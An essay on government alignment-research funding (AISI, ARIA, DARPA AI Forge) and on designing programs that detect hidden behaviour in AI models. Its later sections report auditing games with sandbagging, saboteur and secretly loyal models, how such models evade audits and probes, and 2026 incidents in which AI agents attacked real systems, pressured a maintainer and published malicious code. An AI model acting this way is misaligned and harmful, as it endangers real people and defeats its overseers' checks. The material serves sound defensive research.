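Two British agencies run well-documented public programs for alignment research. The US government called for a program of its own, led by DARPA, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. DARPA has since set one up, but the program doesn't seem to have paid for any research yet.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets two priority questions. The first, which researchers often call AI control, is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

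The fund started with £15 million, or about $20 million according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million (about $36 million at the same rate), somewhat more than the prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards, about 1 for every 13 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000.

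The projects have little in common. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including to the question of when a system should deliberately forget what it has learned about a user. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. The nonprofit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both components use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. AISI doesn't set a single test for ranking these projects, and no such test could rank them.

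AISI separates the people who help applicants from the people who make the final choice. Its own researchers, whom it calls research sponsors, first review short proposals, which must pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spends three or four weeks revising the proposal with a sponsor. A panel that excludes the sponsors, to avoid "advocacy bias", assesses the revised proposal and a selection board decides, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The separation is partial because sponsors also do the reviews that produce the shortlist.

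LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, was on the project's advisory board when it launched. Under the rules, the selection board makes the funding decisions, and AISI takes conflicts of interest into account from the first review onward.

AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the rest. It pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. Grantees can deliver papers, code, experiments or prototypes. They own what they invent but must give the project a free license to use it. If a grantee can't finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back.

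When a grant ends, the Alignment Project team reads a final report and judges whether the grantee delivered what was agreed. This would catch a team that did no work, but it could easily miss a method that doesn't work as well as its inventors believe. The rules don't require an outside group to repeat the experiments, though other researchers may choose to test the published results. NIST in effect repeated teams' experiments when it ran their detectors on hidden data.

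Grantees can also get cloud computing credits, with up to £5 million available at the project's launch, according to the news site DIGIT. The project also offers credits for using commercial models through an API, which lets a researcher's software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. An API is enough for many experiments on a model's behavior, but it doesn't normally provide the model's weights, which most TrojAI detectors needed.

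In February, UK AISI said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* described the program as closed and a similar one as unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason, but the money may have run out, since AISI gave £27 million as the total available in February and later as the amount awarded in the first round.

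### AISI's smaller grants

AISI opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025 for research on AI security, including cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and uses a similar two-stage process with research sponsors. UK AISI's *Grants* tells applicants to propose work that wouldn't happen without the money. It also says AISI may use the results in its own tests of AI models and in its advice to government.

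The older Systemic Safety Grants funded 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million. The projects deal mainly with protecting infrastructure and institutions that use AI, which is related to alignment but doesn't require changing how a model behaves. Two national research funders ran the selection. According to UK AISI's announcement of the awards, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. This process is close to ordinary peer review, and it used many reviewers for a fairly small sum.

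### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's version of DARPA. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once led a DARPA program on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program applies the same idea to AI.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gave the program's budget as £59 million in April 2025. In the original plan, one group of teams would build a language and platform for describing part of the world mathematically, specifying what an AI system had to do there, and checking proofs that it would do so. Another group would do the machine learning. A user could then rely on the proof without trusting the AI system that wrote it. ARIA also funded six teams to work on social questions, including how a specification could reflect society's values.

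In June 2025 ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the second phase of the machine-learning part, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). Before the end of the year, ARIA had moved effort away from that part and expanded the work on languages and proof tools. The program's founding director, who goes by davidad, later handed over to Nora Ammann, and ARIA announced a shift toward practical applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

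ARIA (2025) explained that it expected AI to change society sooner than it had assumed, so the program needed to have an effect sooner. Information technology also gives researchers faster feedback than other fields. ARIA was also concerned that AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks on systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. According to ARIA, the targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The awards average £2.75 million, about six times the size of a typical Alignment Project grant. ARIA also accepts proposals through an open call and reviews them every quarter, but it warns applicants that it may make no awards in a given cycle.

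The new direction makes results easier to check, because a small program can verify a proof mechanically even if an untrustworthy AI system wrote it. But the proof shows only that the software meets its specification, and somebody still has to judge whether the specification is right. The work is also less closely related to alignment than before. A container proven to be secure limits what a badly behaved AI agent can do, which is useful for control, but making a container or a phone more secure doesn't change the agent's aims.

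### What came of the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan assigned DARPA to lead a technology program on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. According to Breaking Defense, the same part of the plan called for the Pentagon to help organize "AI Hackathons", in which outsiders attack the government's AI systems and report what they find.

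In January 2026 the organizers of a program called AI Forge met with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists the 15 resulting challenges as a guide for university teams, and DARPA plans to update them every six months. The guide argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit.

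The guide defines AI control more broadly than AISI does, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". That comes close to alignment itself. Several challenges match the detection problems described at the start:

- tracing an AI agent's failure to its cause after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals
- containing an agent on the assumption that its learned goals may differ from its operator's
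- building tests that predict behavior in use, even when an agent can recognize that it is in a test
- checking AI-generated scientific results when the system knows more than the experts and nobody has the answer yet

For the last of these, testers would lack the kind of ground truth that planted trojans provided. The guide suggests combining expert judgment with AI evaluators, then testing the evaluators.

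DARPA plans to fund the work through university-led "Project Ventures." Each would last up to a year and receive $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information published that June. DARPA expected to make several awards a year, and even the smallest would exceed the average Alignment Project grant of about $600,000. DARPA has not announced a total budget, but five awards in that range would cost between $3.75 million and $15 million.

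A forum of companies, universities and agencies will "identify, fund, and manage" the projects, and a nonprofit will administer the forum, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. In a usual DARPA program, a program manager chooses teams for several years of work. AI Forge also has a manager, Matthew Marge, who told universities to expect a call for abstracts, followed by a "Pitch Day", in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

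The forum is also supposed to give university researchers access to computing and models on the scale leading companies use. DARPA hasn't specified whether this includes model weights. In return, participants are expected to share their inventions with the forum, preferably under an open-source license. DARPA also expects to limit key staff to US citizens and permanent residents, which would exclude many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from leading roles.

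Nearly 130 responses arrived. In the autumn the program's portal, hosted by GovSignals, listed a second set of nine challenges and a new research area, AI assurance. One of the new challenges is keeping control of AI systems that do research and development on their own. AI assurance covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. According to the portal, a new schedule was due on October 23. As of November 2026, sixteen months after the Action Plan, DARPA does not seem to have announced any awards.

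AI Forge's documents call for rigorous benchmarks based on military and intelligence work. But neither the program page nor the request for information names a test and evaluation team. The NIST center would be an obvious candidate, since it is already a partner and NIST tested detectors for Media Forensics and TrojAI.

### Other US programs

NSF is a partner in AI Forge and a much larger funder of AI research generally. It invests more than $700 million a year, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, whose title follows a September 2026 executive order that required NSF to adopt the term. That sum covers everything from basic theory to the use of AI in other sciences, so it doesn't show how much NSF spends on safety. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the joint program in almost the same words as DARPA does and doesn't give NSF's share of the cost.

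DARPA also has several programs with narrower aims that bear on alignment:

- **AI Quantified** is developing mathematical foundations for evaluating what generative AI can do and how safe it is. DARPA planned to work on it with NIST, according to GovCon Wire's *Diving Into 3 Key DARPA AI Programs*.
- **CLARA** combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning to make AI more dependable in tasks such as military planning and medical decisions. Its payments depend partly on demonstrations and on taking part in competitive hackathons, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* explains.
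- **SABER** is building a red team to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* asks for physical, electronic and cyber methods as well as attacks on the AI itself.
- **DICE** deals with groups of AI agents that coordinate without a central controller. A listing by Govly gives it 36 months in three phases, each with its own evaluations.

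These programs look more like the older detection programs than AI Forge does. SABER includes attackers in its tests, and CLARA compares the teams' systems at shared events. These programs are also further from the central problems of alignment, because an aircraft that an enemy can't fool may still have the wrong objective. IARPA's closest program, TrojAI, has ended.

### The main programs compared

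The table covers the British programs and AI Forge. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Program | Budget | Who selects | Length | Computing and models | How the funder judges success | Independent testing | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (AISI) | £27 million | Expert panel and selection board; funders can add their own scores | 4 to 6 months if AISI pays directly, otherwise 6 to 24 | Cloud and API credits | Milestone reports and a final report | Not required | AI developers and policymakers |
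| Challenge Fund (AISI) | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | AISI | – | Case by case | Progress reports and meetings | – | AISI's model testers and policy advisers |
| Systemic Safety Grants (AISI) | £4 million at most | Outside reviewers and an expert panel | – | – | – | – | Institutions and infrastructure that use AI |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | ARIA, in quarterly batches | – | – | Whether AI can help prove real systems correct | Software can check the proofs | Makers and operators of widely used software and hardware |
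| AI Forge (DARPA and NSF) | No total announced; $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Forum of companies, universities and agencies | Up to 1 year | Large-scale computing and leading models | Benchmarks based on military and intelligence work | No tester named | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and AI companies |

Canada and Australia contribute through the British fund, the Alignment Project. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organization CIFAR and the AI safety institute in Australia's industry department. The published list of backers doesn't include any European Union body.

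### Money from companies and foundations

Public money funds only part of the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences also support it. AISI hasn't published a full breakdown, so it isn't clear how much came from taxpayers.

AI companies also make grants directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 per project for research on models whose weights anyone can download. That maximum is a little less than the Alignment Project's minimum grant, and it comes as credit for the company's model-training service, so it can't be used for salaries. Companies presumably spend far more on alignment research by their own staff, but they seldom publish figures that could be compared with government spending.

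Companies give researchers money, computing and access to models that a government might struggle to provide. But they are also helping to pay for research that could reveal faults in their products, and they have some say in what gets funded. In the Alignment Project, each funder may score applications by its own criteria. In AI Forge, companies helped write the research agenda, and company experts may review universities' statements of their capabilities. Nobody seems to have studied whether company involvement has changed which projects win support.

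There is little published criticism of these programs. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the British fund, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented the companies' support as good for public confidence in AI.

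AISI wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the funding agreement. At an AISI webinar in August 2025, applicants said that a university can't usually hire a researcher that fast, and that a late start would use up much of a short grant. AISI replied that the start date was a preference, and that applicants could ask for a later one or include time for hiring in their plans. It would also pay for doctoral students, but only for work done during the project, not for a full four-year degree.

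## Which design choices carry over to alignment research

Alignment research only partly meets the conditions behind the detection programs. It comes closest when the work is detection, such as finding a model's hidden objectives. Theory and the design of training methods aren't detection, so grants suit them better. The verdicts in the table apply to a program that looks for hidden behavior in AI models.

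| Design choice | Condition it depended on | Does alignment research meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Testers can install a known behavior, and it resembles the real thing | The first part yes, the second doubtful | Carries over with changes |
| Hidden-data testing | Methods that run without their inventors, and a neutral tester | Partly, since the best audits still need people | Carries over with changes |
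| Red teams | Skilled attackers and rules that don't weaken them | Yes | Carries over |
| Shared datasets | Labels that stay valid, or money to replace them | Only with money for replacement | Carries over with changes |
| Program-manager discretion | A measurable mission and the power to stop work | For detection, but not for the whole field | Carries over with changes |
| Prizes | Success that a machine can mostly check | Rarely | Does not carry over, except as small bounties |
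| Planned handover | Users who can judge the product, and money after the research | Users exist, but the money needs planning | Carries over |

### Auditing games

Ground truth is the hardest of these conditions to meet. When misbehavior arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about it and can't easily rule out other causes, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains. So they train a model to misbehave in a known way as a stand-in, called a model organism. In an auditing game, one group trains such a model and another tries to find out what is wrong with it.

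In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automatic grader used in its training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent later solved the same game in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when its developers pooled the findings of many runs. Every model in the game had a hidden objective, so the game couldn't measure false alarms.

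AISI's own auditing game included models that were not sandbagging, or hiding their ability during tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models for a blue team to judge. The red team trained two to sandbag by imitating a weaker model, one on almost every kind of task and the other only on hacking exercises. The other three were decoys. One switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and another overused double negatives. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing suspiciously badly.

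The blue team had the models' weights and 160 person-hours. It classified one of the five models correctly, and the only model it considered safe to deploy was a sandbagger. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training the sandbagger it had missed on a single correct answer greatly improved that model's performance, which revealed that it was sandbagging. Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if it had labeled them all benign.

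Anthropic had more success with easier cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it. A human auditor working with an AI agent had two hours to distinguish them from two benign models and classified all five correctly. The agent alone found only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but left it out when summarizing thousands of transcripts. The human found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the most suspicious scores.

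### What access to weights and training data adds

AuditBench is a larger collection, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviors that range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for one country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, succeeding if any guess was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied text openings for the suspect model to complete, raised this to 58.0 percent. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so these figures don't cover false alarms either.

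Access to the models' internals helped less. Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the type of model that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models with stronger training against confessing. The tools helped less partly because the agent often misread good evidence or chased false leads. AISI's blue team had similar trouble with linear probes, which correctly pointed to one sandbagger but also reacted to the decoys' odd behavior. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

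Inspecting a model's training data can reveal more than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favor a particular person under narrow conditions. A fixed set of questioning techniques never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew who the person was, and even then no technique worked more than 17 percent of the time. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out the planted examples, although its precision fell as the examples became rarer.

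TrojAI assumed that the buyer of a model couldn't see its training data. A developer checking its own model has the advantage of holding that data and could let a tester search it. The search will help less with an objective that nobody planted, because the data may contain no examples that reveal it.

### Whether planted behavior resembles the real thing

A detector's score on planted behavior depends heavily on how the testers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the quirks were much easier to detect in some models than in others, and no training method consistently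 made them easiest or hardest to detect across quirks and tools.

The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training, often produced the models whose quirks were hardest to detect. Quirks were usually even harder to detect in 96 further models that had learned them from another model's answers. Success on the usual kind of planted model may therefore be weak evidence that a technique can detect behavior a model picks up during normal training.

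Planting a behavior in a model can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that a good test model must show the planted behavior, keep its general abilities and otherwise produce normal-looking output. All eleven earlier studies reviewed in the paper measured the planted behavior, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

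When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published models by a gentler method, the models recovered much of their general ability. One interpretability tool also improved most on the models that had recovered most. Careless planting can therefore make a detector look worse than it is. The leftover traces in TrojAI's early language models had the opposite effect. Researchers can also misread the effects of planting. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure models of planted misbehavior almost at once.

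A funder can reduce these problems but can't remove them. Testers should use several methods to train the planted models, keep at least one method secret from the detector teams, and check each model for damage. They should also try crude detectors, like the one-byte detector that exposed the flaws in the 1999 intrusion data. If a detector that uses only response length can find the planted models, the testers need to rebuild them.

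### Natural cases from 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI systems behaved harmfully without anyone having planted the behavior. In July, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with internet access switched on. AI agents acted against real people or organizations in ten of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of the company's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

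Anthropic found four more incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, in which models that had been told they had no internet access broke into real systems. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic also recounts a case outside any test, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer to make him change his mind about rejecting its code.

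The incidents in Anthropic's own tests differ from most planted cases. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, but they pursued that exercise recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. By contrast, the planted saboteurs had a motive to harm the company, and AuditBench's models had secret preferences and habits. In January, Treutlein and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's audits would catch an overt saboteur. Later that year, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Both statements can be true because the January test included no reckless models.

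Natural cases are also difficult to label. Anthropic first said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later decided it had read too much into what the models wrote. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's researchers studied the July incident in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

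Everyone agrees on what the model did, so researchers can use the incidents to test a detector of harmful actions. The incidents are much less suitable for testing a detector of deception, because whether an action counts as deceptive depends on what the model "believed".

There are also very few incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one because the relevant transcripts weren't in the set. A later search of 481 million found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Four cases are too few to train a detector well or to estimate a miss rate reliably. AISI's ten runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online.

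Natural cases are most useful as a check on planted ones. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on its incidents, and one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. A test set of only planted saboteurs might never have revealed that weakness.

### What thirty successes prove

Suppose a detector finds all 30 planted cases in a hidden test. If it misses a share *p* of such cases in the long run, the chance that it misses none of 30 is

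(1 − *p*)³⁰.

If a detector catches all 30 cases in a test, a funder can say with 95 percent confidence only that it misses no more than about 9.5 percent of such cases. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would require a perfect score on 59 cases, and lowering it to 1 percent would require 299. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 30 models contain only three behaviors, with ten copies of each, a detector may find all ten copies of a behavior or none. The test then has closer to three cases than 30, and the limit rises to 63 percent. The same limit applies to Anthropic's audit, which found all three saboteurs. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their ten models, including those in a trial game, are too few for quantitative guarantees.

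Planting more cases of one type of behavior doesn't show how well a test detects other types. Anthropic could not have learned how often its audits miss recklessness by testing them on three hundred saboteurs. A tester should therefore report results by type of behavior and spend new money on new types before making more cases of the old ones.

### Hidden tests and red teams

Like TrojAI's detectors, AI auditing agents can work through a set of hidden models without help from the people who built the agents. But TrojAI's detectors ran without network access, and many agents run on a commercial model that they reach over the internet. AuditBench's agent, for example, used Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester would have to host a model for the agents or allow one closely monitored connection. Open internet access would be hard to justify after the July incidents.

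TrojAI also excluded people from detection because its goal was an automatic tool. For now, an alignment program that excluded them would lose some of its best detectors, since a human found two of Anthropic's three saboteur models. It could hold timed human audits alongside the automatic tests. These audits are expensive because each one needs new models or a team that hasn't learned the answers.

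Red teams carry over most easily, and AISI's game shows how much they matter. In the trial game, the red team made only a token effort, and simple questioning caught most of the problems. When the red team made a serious effort, the blue team lost. It lost even though the rules barred the red team from training its models to evade tools that read their internals. AISI set this rule to represent a developer that keeps such tools out of training. A later round should drop it, because a hostile developer wouldn't follow it.

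The scoring also has to guard against idle strategies, as the Cyber Grand Challenge found. AISI's game did this well because, to win, the blue team had to catch every sandbagger, clear every innocent model and give understandable evidence. A team that called every model innocent would have been right about three of them but would not have won.

### Shared models, managers and prizes

Several groups have published their models with planted behaviors, which lets newcomers start work without training their own. These collections will become outdated faster than speech recordings did. AuditBench's main models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, and results on them may not hold for newer systems. Published answers can also enter the training data of future auditing agents, which could then recognize a planted behavior instead of discovering it. A funder should release test models only after their last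 official use and set a date after which nobody should report scores on them.

Giving program managers discretion works only if their mission is measurable. Managers can measure success at finding hidden behavior in AI systems, but making those systems pursue what people intend is too broad a mission. ARPA-E's managers did no detectable harm to early results when they overruled reviewers, but their goals were fairly concrete. The detection field is also small. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, for example, worked on the 2025 game, AISI's game, AuditBench and the saboteur study. A good manager would probably have ties to several applicants, so the agency would need clear conflict-of-interest rules, and an outside tester would matter even more.

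Prizes are a poor fit for alignment research because nobody can easily check the most valuable result, that a model has no hidden objectives. In the AI Cyber Challenge setting, automatic checks let many bad patches through, even though the patched program at least had to run. Failures are easier to demonstrate, so a funder could pay a bounty for an input that reliably makes a model do something its developer has ruled out, or for a planted model that gets past the leading detector. These bounties would support the red team, but the detector teams would still need contracts.

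### Handing over a detector

The first users of an alignment detector would be AI companies and government testers such as AISI. Both already audit models before release, so they can judge a new tool and have a reason to try it. This is a better starting point than Semantic Forensics had.

A tool that works in the laboratory may not help its users. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". In one AuditBench case, a tool detected signs that a model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent using it kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of their runs, agents that could use a text-completion tool never did. The program should therefore score each detector on how well it works for its intended users, whether people or agents, and pay to fit it into their audits.

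AI companies have a conflict of interest as customers for detection tools, because a better detector could delay their own products. A government tester should also receive every tool, so that adoption doesn't depend only on the companies.

### Objections to such a program

Detection is better suited to fixed metrics than most alignment research, since several groups have already scored auditors on known cases. Many alignment researchers would say that the field is too young for fixed metrics, and UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent". For most of the field, this is a good reason to rely on grants. A detection program's metric can also change during the program, as TrojAI's did. The tester should be free to change it between rounds, with reasons, but not during a round.

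Leaderboards encourage teams to game the test, and the scores on DARPA's published intrusion recordings show how far this can go. Hiding the test set and limiting submissions helps a great deal. TrojAI did both, and its teams didn't learn the test set. Teams may also neglect any behavior the test leaves out, which is harder to notice. The only remedy is to keep adding behaviors to the test, including ones suggested by real incidents.

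A four-year program is slow compared with AI development. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 involved models from an early version of Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, and the company was already testing their successors when it published its assessment. AISI admits that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved. A program can keep up if it commits to a tester and a test method but waits to choose the models. If teams hand over working software, the tester can run last year's detectors on this year's models to learn how quickly the detectors go out of date. If a new kind of model makes the whole approach obsolete, the manager should be able to stop the program.

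The hardest objection to answer is that companies control access to the best models. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on real records of Anthropic's internal work, which outsiders couldn't have done. Companies do give some outside testers access. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report that AISI tested four leading models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate its incidents with access to staff and confidential information. But the first agreement lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension.

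Models with public weights are good enough for developing detectors. For the final test, a company could run the detectors on its own computers with the government's tester present, so that it never has to hand over its weights. A funder should get the company's written agreement to this before paying for the last phase. Otherwise, the program could produce detectors that nobody has tried on the models that matter most.

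Some defensive work can also make AI more dangerous. In AISI's game, training on one correct answer exposed sandbagging, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so using it to test for dangerous skills could strengthen those skills. Red teams will also learn how to hide behavior better. The program can limit these risks by planting harmless quirks where they work as well as harmful ones, keeping the most effective hiding methods private for a time, and isolating every test from the internet. However, outside researchers can't check methods that are kept private. GARD took the safer course of banning new attacks, but this made the test of its defenses easier.

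Some researchers may not want money from a defense agency, and residency rules like AI Forge's may exclude others. There doesn't seem to be a good measure of how many alignment researchers would refuse such funding. A civilian agency could run the program with few changes, since nothing in the design requires a military sponsor. If DARPA runs it, NSF could fund the teams that need foreign staff, and the contracts should guarantee the right to publish.

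### A sketch of one program

A program that meets these conditions could last three years and aim only to find hidden behavior in language models before release. A program manager would choose four to six teams to build detectors, and NIST's AI center would test them. A separate contractor would build the test models, some with planted hidden behavior and some without, so that no organization both wrote the test and graded it. Testing would have its own budget.

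| Phase | Months | Work | Test set | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1–6 | Build and check the first models | 20 planted, 20 innocent | Crude detectors do no better than guessing, and the models keep their general abilities |
| 1 | 7–15 | Develop automatic detectors | 60 planted, 60 innocent | A detector beats an agent that can only chat, including on models made by a secret training method |
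| 2 | 16–24 | Red team studies the detectors and builds models to evade them; people hold timed audits | 60 new planted, 60 new innocent, and reconstructions of real incidents | A detector still beats the chat-only agent |
| 3 | 25–36 | Companies and government testers use the surviving detectors in their own audits | A final hidden set based on current models, and the users' unreleased models | End of program |

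Each of the 60 planted models would have a different behavior, so finding all 60 would imply a miss rate of at most about 5 percent for behaviors of the kinds included. Sixty different behaviors is a demanding target, since AuditBench has only 14. The innocent models would include decoys with odd but harmless habits. The main score would be the share of planted behaviors found with no more than three false alarms among the 60 innocent models. The tester would report the reconstructed incidents separately, because they are too few to average with the rest.

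In the last phase, the companies' own models would have no ground truth, so users would record how many alarms each detector raised, how long an investigator needed to check each one, and how many turned out to be real problems. Users could judge from these figures whether a detector was worth using, but not what it had missed.

The stopping rules would be public from the start. A team would lose its funding if it failed to beat the chat-only agent two rounds in a row, unless the manager gave written reasons for keeping it. The tester would retire a test set after two rounds, or immediately if it leaked. Any test in which a model reached an outside network would stop until the tester found out how. If no company had agreed by month 24 to let the detectors examine its unreleased models, the manager would cancel that part of phase 3 and use the money to test the best public models.

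The program would end after phase 2 if the red team's models defeated every detector. The funder should publish that result promptly, because AI companies already rely on such audits when deciding whether a model is safe to release.
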